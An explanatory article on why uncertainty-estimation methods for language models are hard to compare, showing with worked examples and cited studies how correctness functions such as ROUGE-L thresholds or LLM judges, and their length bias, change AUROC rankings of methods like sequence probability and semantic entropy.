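# Why uncertainty estimates for language models are hard to compare across methods

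## How an uncertainty estimate is computed and scored

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns a model's answer a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. A large language model writes fluent text whether or not it has the relevant fact, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. A system with a reliable number could use it to decide when to decline to answer, warn the user or look the fact up first. There are many procedures for producing such a number, called uncertainty methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) categorizes 35 of them.

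To rank these methods, researchers start with a set of questions with known answers. For each question, they generate an answer, compute an uncertainty estimate, and label that answer right or wrong. They then measure how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones across the whole set. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) explains its method with the question "What is the capital of France?", which is also enough to illustrate this whole procedure.

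### Generating the answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature (T). The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, then "Paris" stays at 0.8 when T = 1, rises to 0.94 when T = 0.5, and falls to 0.67 when T = 2. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore much like greedy decoding, while raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more frequent.

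Studies differ in how they generate the answer to be judged. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples it at temperature T = 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses the greedy answer. Many methods also need further answers to the same question, sampled at a higher temperature so that they vary. The number of these further answers is the sampling budget, N, which was ten in both studies.

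### Computing the uncertainty

The simplest methods use the probabilities of a single answer. Write p₁ for the probability of its first token given the question, p₂ for the second token given the question and the first, and so on up to p_L for an answer of L tokens. The sequence probability is the product:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Put a minus sign in front and it becomes an uncertainty. Every factor is at most 1, so a longer answer tends to come out as more uncertain. If each token has probability 0.9, the one-token answer "Paris" gets 0.9, while a six-token sentence stating the same fact gets 0.53. Length normalisation takes the geometric mean instead:

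p̄(answer) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

This is 0.9 in both cases. Perplexity, which many results tables report, is 1 divided by this quantity. Whether to normalise is an open question. Kuhn and colleagues interpret normalising as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true. But when a trivia question calls for one or two words, a long answer may well be a sign of trouble, and normalising removes it.

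G-NLL, which Aichberger and colleagues proposed, is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer:

G-NLL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L), taking the likeliest token at each step

For the six-token sentence, G-NLL is 0.63. The argument for G-NLL starts from a scoring rule that gives credit only to a distribution's most likely output. Under that rule, the uncertainty that remains for a fixed model is one minus the probability of its most likely output, and using the negative logarithm of that probability instead leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Greedy decoding only approximates the most likely output, because the most likely first token can lead to an unlikely continuation. When the judged answer is the greedy one, G-NLL and sequence probability rank answers identically. A third name for this in the literature is maximum sequence probability.

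Entropy methods look at the spread of answers the model might have given. Predictive entropy is

PE = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over every possible answer y

Nobody can compute this sum directly, since vocabularies run to over a hundred thousand tokens and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead sample N answers and average their negative log-probabilities:

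PE ≈ −(1/N) × [log p(y₁) + … + log p(y_N)]

Here y₁ to y_N are whole answers. Entropy estimates from few samples can be badly off, and some are biased.

Kuhn and colleagues used the capital of France to show a different weakness. Let the model give "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.94. Now replace "Rome" with "It's Paris". The entropy is still 0.94, although the model is now nearly settled on the fact and undecided only about the phrasing. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before computing the entropy:

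P(c) = Σ p(y) over the answers y in meaning group c

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

"Paris" and "It's Paris" have a combined probability of 0.9, "London" keeps 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Two answers belong to the same group if a second model judges that each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier trained for entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their question-answering tests, and rescaled the group probabilities to sum to 1 because sums of length-normalised probabilities can exceed 1.

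Discrete semantic entropy drops the token probabilities and counts:

P(c) = (number of sampled answers in group c) / N

If nine of ten sampled answers mean Paris and one means London, the result is again 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this form because GPT-4's output probabilities were not available when they ran their experiments.

Entropy is computed for a question and sequence probability for a single answer, so two different answers to the same question share an entropy but can have very different sequence probabilities. Entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a model has instead absorbed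 a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the discrete semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

Another family of methods puts the question back to the model. P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt shows the model the question and its proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the method reads off the probability of "(A)":

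uncertainty = 1 − P(True)

The name P(True) covers several procedures. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version that first lists five sampled answers as brainstormed ideas, and it did significantly better on short-answer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues listed all the sampled answers in the prompt, along with as many as 20 solved examples. For GPT-4, whose probabilities they could not read, they asked a yes-or-no version of the question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies. So rows marked P(True) in two different papers may not refer to the same method.

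Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalised confidence, is cruder. The prompt asks the model for a number c between 0 and 100 expressing how sure it is:

uncertainty = 1 − c/100

Trained probes work from the model's hidden state, the vector h of numbers that it computes on the way to its next token. In the common version a logistic regression learns, from answers already marked right or wrong, to predict correctness:

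uncertainty = 1 − σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An earlier version by Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", retrained the whole model on 30 sampled answers per question. Both versions need labelled training answers, so the labelling rule becomes part of the method. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two probes as separate entries, one trained on labels from a language model and the other on labels from word overlap.

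These methods need different levels of access to the model. Black-box access provides only the model's text output, grey-box access adds some token probabilities, and white-box access provides the full internals, which in practice requires running the model oneself.

| Method | Answers needed | Access | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, its length-normalised form, G-NLL | 1 | Grey-box | No |
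| Predictive entropy | N | Grey-box | No |
| Semantic entropy | N, plus a model to group them | Grey-box | No |
| Discrete semantic entropy | N, plus a model to group them | Black-box | No |
| P(True) | 1, or N with brainstormed answers | Grey-box; black-box if estimated by repeated asking | Optional examples in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Black-box | No |
| Trained probe | 1 | White-box | Yes |

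The classification is not entirely standard. Kang and colleagues list P(True) as black-box, although in its original form it reads a token probability.

### Labelling the answer

The model's answer must now be checked against the reference, "Paris". The rule or model that decides whether they match is called the correctness function. Older correctness functions count shared words. A common one is the F1 score used with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). The answer "Paris" scores 1. "France's capital is Paris" has four words, one of which matches, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. ROUGE-L, also common, makes a similar comparison using the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same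 order, gaps allowed.

AUROC, the usual final score, needs yes-or-no labels, so the evaluator has to pick a threshold. Farquhar and colleagues and Aichberger and colleagues both used 0.5 for short answers, and at that threshold the sentence about France's capital counts as wrong. It would count as right at 0.3, which Santilli and colleagues used in their experiments.

Word overlap with a one-word reference is close to useless for scoring full sentences, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to act as the correctness function. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked it a yes-or-no question: do the two answers mean the same thing? They checked a sample of its verdicts by hand. Aichberger and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the judge.

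### Measuring the separation

Each question has now yielded an uncertainty and a label. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares the two over the whole set:

AUROC = P(a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one)

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, suppose a model answers three questions correctly, with uncertainties 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrongly, with uncertainties 0.4 and 0.9. This gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 has higher uncertainty than all three right answers, and the wrong answer at 0.4 has higher uncertainty than the right answers at 0.1 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about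 0.83.

AUROC measures only how well a method ranks answers by uncertainty, so dividing every uncertainty by ten would leave it at 0.83. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely the uncertainties match actual error rates. If a method is calibrated, one in five of the answers it gives a 20 per cent chance of being wrong is wrong.

In the same toy example, changing one label can change the AUROC substantially, even though the model's answers and their uncertainties stay the same. If a stricter correctness function marks the answer at 0.1 as wrong, the right answers are at 0.2 and 0.5 and the wrong ones at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Only three of the six pairs are then in order, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. If a more lenient function instead accepts the answer at 0.4, the only wrong answer is at 0.9, above all the right ones, and the AUROC is 1. A single label matters far less in real test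 sets, which are much larger. But *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness functions differ in their labels often enough to change how the methods rank.

### Why every score belongs to a protocol

There is no reference for how uncertain a model should be about an answer, even when the answer itself can be looked up, like the capital of France. Santilli and colleagues call this lack of ground-truth uncertainty labels a fundamental challenge, and it remains one. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe the workaround as three choices: a target that has a truth value (usually the correctness of the answer), a criterion for deciding whether the answer meets it, and a metric for how well the uncertainty tracks the result.

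Ielanskyi and colleagues put the usual arrangement into one expression:

score = Cor[u(question; θᵤ), incorrectness(answer, reference; θ_c)]

Cor is a measure of rank agreement, most often AUROC. The symbol θᵤ stands for the settings of the uncertainty method, such as N and the temperature, and θ_c for those of the correctness function, such as a threshold or a judge's prompt. A published AUROC is the value of this expression for one choice of θᵤ and θ_c, one model, and one set of questions. All these choices make up the evaluation protocol.

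The choice of test questions can affect an uncertainty estimate's score a good deal. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest P(IK) model on trivia questions alone. Its AUROC was 0.864 on held-out trivia and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of dataset and model. Those figures come from sentence-length answers. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers made the questions harder by leaving the passages out, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. That was sensible for their purpose, but another team could reasonably include the passages.

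Ielanskyi and colleagues tabulated the protocols of 14 works. Most use the same task, with eleven testing on question answering, but the works differ in how they label answers as correct or incorrect. Five use ROUGE, five use an LLM judge, and the rest use human raters or other overlap scores. Santilli and colleagues had earlier written in *On the Protocol for Evaluating Uncertainty in Generative Question-Answering Tasks* (2024) that, because protocols differ, the values that papers report are "often incomparable, and sometimes even directly conflicting".

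## Sequence probability ranked high in one study and low in another

Published results conflict on whether sequence probability, one of the cheapest uncertainty methods, is also a good one.

Sequence probability did well in the *LM-Polygraph* benchmark, which Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues (2023) built around a software library of uncertainty methods. They compared 27 methods and variants on greedy answers from two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2. One of their datasets was CoQA, which consists of questions about supplied passages. They gave each answer a ROUGE-L score between 0 and 1 instead of labelling it right or wrong. Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio, is based on how much the average score of the remaining answers rises as a system discards the most uncertain ones. It divides the gain over discarding at random by the gain an oracle would make by discarding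 the worst answers first. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random.

With Vicuna on CoQA, sequence probability scored 0.35, semantic entropy 0.32 and perplexity 0.11. With Llama 2, the scores were 0.44, 0.43 and 0.32, respectively. No method beat sequence probability on CoQA with either model, but when Vicuna translated from German, perplexity scored 0.41 and sequence probability 0.32.

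Farquhar and colleagues made almost every choice differently. They used full-sentence answers, no supporting passages, GPT-4 as the judge and AUROC as the metric. They did not test plain sequence probability, and Aichberger and colleagues found the same omission in several other prominent papers. The closest method to it that Farquhar and colleagues tested, entropy that ignores meaning, used length-normalised probabilities and scored far below semantic entropy.

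The conflict becomes visible only when the same methods are evaluated under both kinds of protocol. Santilli, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in a workshop paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, using word overlap in one evaluation and an LLM judge in the other, and traced the conflicting conclusions to answer length. In their longer 2025 paper, Santilli and colleagues write that length may have inflated the high rank of sequence probability in *LM-Polygraph*.

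### How a long right answer raises the score

Sequence probability makes long answers look uncertain, and word overlap also penalises length. Suppose the reference has r words, and an answer of n words contains all of them in the right order. Recall is then 1, precision is r/n, and

ROUGE-L F1 = 2r / (n + r)

When the reference is one word, a one-word answer scores 1, a six-word answer 0.29 and a twelve-word answer 0.15, although all three may be right. A long correct answer can therefore be labelled "wrong" and also receive a high uncertainty, which the evaluation counts as an error the uncertainty method caught.

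Five invented answers to questions about capital cities show the effect. In each answer, every word is one token and all tokens have the same probability.

| Answer | In fact | Probability per token | Sequence probability | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | Right |
| Ottawa | Right | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | Right |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | Right | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.29 | Wrong |
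| Sydney (for Australia) | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Wrong |
| The capital of Turkey is Istanbul | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0 | Wrong |

The true labels give six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Sequence probability orders five of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. In the sixth, it ranks the short wrong answer "Sydney" above the long right answer about Tokyo. Length-normalised probability orders all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

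ROUGE-L changes the Tokyo answer's label to incorrect. There are again six pairs, and sequence probability now orders all of them correctly, while length-normalised probability fails on "Ottawa" against the Tokyo answer. The two methods have swapped ranks, with an AUROC of 1 for sequence probability and 0.83 for its normalised form. Even the number of words in the answer works well as an uncertainty estimate under these labels, with its AUROC rising from 0.58 to 0.83.

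Fadeeva and colleagues used the ROUGE-L score directly instead of applying a threshold, but the bias remains because the score itself falls as answers get longer. The bias could have been large on CoQA, where the reference answers average 2.7 tokens and the models could write up to 20.

### Independent and correlated label errors

Every correctness function makes some mistakes, and mistakes alone need not change a ranking. Santilli and colleagues work out when they do. Let A be the AUROC a method would have under the true labels. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose that, among answers that are truly right, the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, and likewise among those that are truly wrong. Their expression for the measured AUROC then simplifies to

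measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

The factor (a + b − 1) depends only on the correctness function, so it is the same for every uncertainty method. If a and b are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8. A method with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better method still ranks higher as long as a + b is greater than 1 and the test set is large enough to average out random variation.

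The formula fails when the mistakes are related to the score. If a correctness function tends to wrongly accept answers that the method is confident about, or wrongly reject those it is unsure about, the measured AUROC is too high, and the opposite mistakes make it too low. The size of this distortion differs between methods, so their ranking can change, and a larger test set does not help.

Both cases occur in the capital-city example. There a is 1 and b is 2/3, so the formula predicts that the score for sequence probability should fall from 0.83 to 0.72. It rose to 1 instead, because the mislabelled Tokyo answer had the lowest sequence probability of the three right answers. The score for length-normalised probability fell to 0.83, as predicted. The Tokyo answer ranks in the middle of the three right answers by that measure, so mislabelling it doesn't push the score above or below the prediction.

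Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words, like length, can link the two kinds of error, because they can lower both an answer's probability and its overlap with the reference.

### The same answers under eleven labelling rules

*LM-Polygraph* and the study by Farquhar and colleagues used different models, prompts, datasets and metrics as well as different correctness functions, so their published numbers are not enough to identify why the rankings differ. Santilli and colleagues (2025) therefore changed only the correctness labels. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the models decoded greedily. Seven correctness functions, some of them at several thresholds,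 gave eleven labelling rules. The LLM judge was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with the prompt that Farquhar and colleagues had used. Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as if it were an uncertainty method.

The ranking of the methods changed with the labelling rule. Answer length alone was competitive under word-overlap rules and under rules that compare embeddings (vectors meant to represent a text's meaning), but it ranked last under the LLM judge. A baseline that ignores an answer's content should not detect errors well, so its success under the overlap rules is strong evidence that the labels they produce depend on length.

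The rank correlations behind these results, given in the table below, show which methods gained. Each method's sign is set so that a higher value means more confidence, so a positive correlation with a set of labels means the method tends to be more confident in answers those labels mark as correct.

| Method | With answer length | With ROUGE-L F1 labels (0.3) | With LLM judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
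| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probe trained on word-overlap labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on LLM judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Sequence probability ranks above semantic entropy under ROUGE-L and below it under the judge, which reproduces the original conflict on a single set of answers. Even after dividing by length, perplexity indicates somewhat more confidence in longer answers, possibly because the routine words in a full sentence are easy to predict. ROUGE-L gives those answers lower scores, so perplexity does worse than chance under ROUGE-L but better than chance under the judge.

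The choice of labels affects the probes even more, because the probes are trained on them. A probe trained on word-overlap labels largely learned to prefer short answers. It predicts ROUGE-L labels about as well as sequence probability does, and it predicts the judge's labels about as badly.

To find out which labels were reliable, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer 450 questions, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and obtained four human labels for every answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The ranges below cover the four sets of human labels.

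| Labelling rule | Correlation of labels with answer length | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.45–0.47 |
| SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47–0.50 |
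| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| LLM judge | 0.0 | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.82–0.87 |

The human label sets agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, and the judge agreed with them almost as closely. So did AlignScore, a smaller model trained to score whether one text is factually consistent with another. BERTScore compares texts using embeddings of each word, while SentenceBERT uses one embedding for the whole text.

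In *LM-Polygraph*, Fadeeva and colleagues used BERTScore as a second measure of answer quality, and sequence probability again came first on CoQA with both models. The two measures probably share the same bias, because BERTScore labels track length as closely as any in the table, so the second result may not be independent support for the first.

### A threshold on F1 limits the length of a right answer

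Some of the zeros and low values in the table come from the threshold. The formula for ROUGE-L F1 shows why. An answer that contains the whole reference reaches a threshold t only if

n ≤ r × (2/t − 1)

At t = 0.5 the answer can have at most three times as many words as the reference. At 0.3 the limit is about 5.7 times, and at 0.1 it is 19 times. When the reference is one word, an answer written as a complete sentence almost always has more than three words, so a threshold of 0.5 marks nearly everything wrong. A rule that gives every answer the same label has a kappa of 0.

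Lowering the threshold can help on one dataset and hurt on another. On TriviaQA, Santilli and colleagues found kappas of 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 and below 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, the kappas were 0.10 to 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.38 to 0.48 at 0.3, so a threshold tuned on either dataset would have worked poorly on the other.

Word overlap can still work when answers are as short as the references. Kuhn and colleagues put ten solved trivia questions in the prompt, which made their model reply in a few words. When they checked 200 answers by hand, their ROUGE-L labels were right for 96 per cent on TriviaQA and 89 per cent on CoQA. Raising the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 on TriviaQA lowered the model's measured accuracy from 50.6 to 45.6 per cent but barely changed the AUROCs, which rose from 0.828 to 0.835 for semantic entropy and from 0.802 to 0.810 for length-normalised entropy.

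Results were less stable on CoQA, where answers vary more in length. Semantic entropy scored 0.767 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.738 at 0.5 and 0.675 when only an exact match counted as correct. Its lead over length-normalised entropy shrank from 0.014 to 0.002. The methods ranked in the same order throughout, but a lead of 0.002 is too small to justify preferring one method.

The choice of threshold therefore needs to be on record, and later papers do not always report it correctly. The inventory by Santilli and colleagues disagrees with the original papers in three places:

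- It lists a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues. Their main experiments used 0.3, and 0.5 appears only in the robustness check above.
- It lists 0.5 for *LM-Polygraph* as well, which used no threshold.
- It lists an F1 threshold of 0.3 for Farquhar and colleagues, who used 0.5. They applied it only to short answers, so their main results, which come from full sentences, do not depend on it.

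The inventory also covers five other papers. Duan and colleagues (2024) weight tokens by relevance, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a model's internal states, and Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) propose semantic density. Aichberger and colleagues (2025) sample answers that differ in meaning, in a separate paper from the one that introduced G-NLL. Vashurin and colleagues (2025) extended *LM-Polygraph* into a larger benchmark. The table below gives the inventory with the three entries corrected.

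| Paper | Correctness function | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3; 0.5 as a check |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | ROUGE-L F1; BERTScore | None |
| Farquhar and colleagues | LLM judge for sentences; SQuAD F1 for short answers | None for the judge; 0.5 for F1 |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L F1; SentenceBERT | 0.5; 0.9 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
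| Aichberger and colleagues (2025) | ROUGE-1 F1; ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | AlignScore | 0.5 |

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ignoring word order. A range means the researchers reported results at many thresholds, so readers can at least see whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

### The case for an LLM judge

Santilli and colleagues recommend an LLM judge wherever one is practical. It makes fewer mistakes than word overlap, and in their data its labels show no link to answer length. The main alternative among the overlap scores is ROUGE-L recall, which extra words cannot lower. But it matches human judgments less well, and a model can raise its score by listing several candidates. For example, "Istanbul, Izmir or Ankara" gets full recall when the reference is "Ankara".

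They advise checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task or dataset, because a judge's reliability can vary with the model and the prompt. Their own check covered only short factual questions, with answers from a single model. A judge also needs much more computation than a word count, although the result for AlignScore suggests that a small specialised model is good enough for questions like these.

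A more serious problem arises when the same model judges the answers and forms part of the uncertainty method. Its mistakes can then affect both the uncertainty estimates and the correctness labels, which inflates the score, just as length does. Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because judges make few mistakes. In their study, Qwen2.5-72B labelled the training answers for one probe and also judged the test answers. That probe's correlation with the test labels was 0.4 when Qwen was the judge and 0.3 when AlignScore was. The correlation for semantic entropy, which did not use Qwen's labels, was also 0.1 lower under AlignScore, so there is no sign in these rounded figures that the probe gained an unfair advantage.

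Other shared biases would be harder to notice than length. For example, when a method asks the model to state its confidence in words, the vocabulary or style of the response might influence both the stated confidence and the judge. Santilli and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it.

The human annotators were told to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and to ignore what they knew about the subject. High agreement with their labels therefore shows only that a judge is good at matching answers to references. If a reference is wrong or out of date, the judge and the annotators will both mark a true answer as wrong.

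## Picking the judge that favours a method

Researchers who use an LLM judge must choose its model, prompt and temperature, and many researchers don't use one. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. Of these, 26 used an LLM judge, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching and 11 used embedding similarity, with some papers using more than one. In seven papers, they could not identify the correctness function. Of the 61 papers with automatic labels, only 14 checked those labels against human ones. Researchers testing a new uncertainty method can therefore choose from many accepted correctness functions and seldom have to defend their choice.

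Ielanskyi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how much a method's ranking can improve when the correctness function is chosen to favour it. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods on question-answering datasets and counted how often each reached the top three. As a reference, they used an average over many LLM judges. Then, for each method, they searched for the correctness function, including its threshold and other settings, that made the method look best. The table shows nine of the 14 methods.

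| Method | Share of top-three finishes, average over judges | Share with the most favourable correctness function |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
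| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability uses only the least likely token in the answer. TokenSAR, from Duan and colleagues, weights each token by how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is removed. A method ranked at random among 14 would reach the top three about 21 per cent of the time.

Every method except TokenSAR reached the top three more often when the labels were chosen to suit it. With the reference labels, length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three more often than G-NLL. With labels chosen to suit it, G-NLL did so in 69 per cent of comparisons, a higher share than any method achieved with the reference labels. Three of the paper's four authors had proposed G-NLL, so the result is hardly self-serving. Answer length also gained, as expected from the length bias of word-overlap labels.

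The experiment shows how far a method's apparent rank could change if someone chose the correctness function to favour it. It isn't evidence that anyone has done so. But a milder version could happen without bad intent. A researcher whose method does badly under ROUGE-L may reasonably suspect the labels, switch to a judge, and stop looking once the method does well.

All the reference values are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests they come from only 16 comparisons. Minimum token log-probability therefore probably went from two top-three finishes to eight. The second-column values for perplexity and both forms of semantic entropy are not multiples of one-sixteenth, so they may come from a different number of comparisons, and I would put less weight on those increases.

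One of the judges a researcher could pick this way is faulty. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of two overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-2, returns zero when either text has fewer than four words for BLEU or fewer than two for ROUGE-2. If the reference is "Paris", every answer gets zero on both scores and is marked wrong.

### What random labelling errors do

Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common, and that a correctness function flips each label with probability p, regardless of the question or the answer. AUROC compares an answer labelled wrong with an answer labelled right. Write A for the true AUROC. Any such pair falls into one of three cases:

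- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The answer labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty with probability A.
- Both labels are false, with probability p². The answer labelled wrong is really the right one, so it has the higher uncertainty with probability 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is false, with probability 2p(1 − p). The two answers are then both right or both wrong in fact, and each is equally likely to have the higher uncertainty.

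Adding the cases gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − p)² + (1 − A)p² + p(1 − p) = A(1 − 2p) + p

This is the formula from Santilli and colleagues with a and b both equal to 1 − p, so a true AUROC of 0.8 with p = 0.1 again gives 0.74. (An intermediate line of the published derivation swaps the weights of the first two cases, but the result is correct.) The same flip rate has a different effect when the classes are unequal.

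The loss is 2p(A − 0.5), so a good method loses more than a poor one, but their order stays the same only on average. A single run of a judge produces one set of false labels, and in a finite test set these may fall on answers that favour one method. As Ielanskyi and colleagues point out, random noise that isn't averaged out acts like an error tied to particular questions.

### Errors that depend on the question

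For errors of that kind, Ielanskyi and colleagues split the AUROC into parts. Let f_r be the share of false labels among the answers labelled right, and f_w the share among those labelled wrong. Let A_t be the method's AUROC on the correctly labelled answers, and A_f its AUROC on the falsely labelled ones, scored with their true labels. Then

measured AUROC = A_t(1 − f_r)(1 − f_w) − A_f × f_r × f_w + 0.5(f_r + f_w)

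The ranking can change because A_t and A_f vary between methods, while the two shares are the same for every method. If one in ten labels is false on each side, a method with 0.80 for both A_t and A_f has a measured AUROC of 0.74. A method with 0.85 on the correctly labelled answers has a measured AUROC of about 0.78, even if it does much worse on the rest.

The formula probably understates the problem. It assumes that a method is equally likely to order a mixed pair, one with exactly one false label, either way. Ielanskyi and colleagues justify this by symmetry and confirmed the formula on synthetic data, but real errors need not be symmetrical, as length bias shows. With one false label in ten on each side, mixed pairs make up 18 per cent of all pairs, and pairs with two false labels make up 1 per cent. If a method's order agrees with the labels on 90 per cent of the mixed pairs and A_t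 is still 0.80, its measured AUROC is between 0.81 and 0.82 instead of 0.74.

Ilia and Aziz looked for such effects by comparing automatic labels with human ones. They tested seven uncertainty methods on greedy answers from four small Llama and Qwen models, with 100 human-labelled answers for each combination of model and question set. They also used F1 to measure how well each correctness function reproduced the human right-or-wrong labels.

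When Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, stated confidence ranked first under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Correctness functions with an F1 above 0.7 lowered its AUROC by 0.11 on average and gave it a mean rank of 2.3. Functions with an F1 between 0.3 and 0.7 lowered its AUROC by 0.22 and gave it a mean rank of 4.3. The AUROC of the last-place method, which counts how many sampled answers do not contradict the judged one, fell by only 0.07 with the first group of functions and 0.05 with the second.

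Random errors would also lower the best method's score the most, but they would not on average move it from first place to fourth. Some of the fall is to be expected, since a method in first place can only go down, and with 100 answers chance can affect the ranking. Ilia and Aziz found similar patterns when they resampled the questions. They also found that a correctness function's F1 only roughly indicated how much it would distort the ranking. Even among functions with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9, agreement with the human ranking of methods varied considerably.

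### How much the score varies from judge to judge

Ielanskyi and colleagues built their judges from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models, run at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. In one prompt they asked the same-meaning question from Farquhar and colleagues, and in the other they presented the reference as an example and asked whether the proposed answer was correct.

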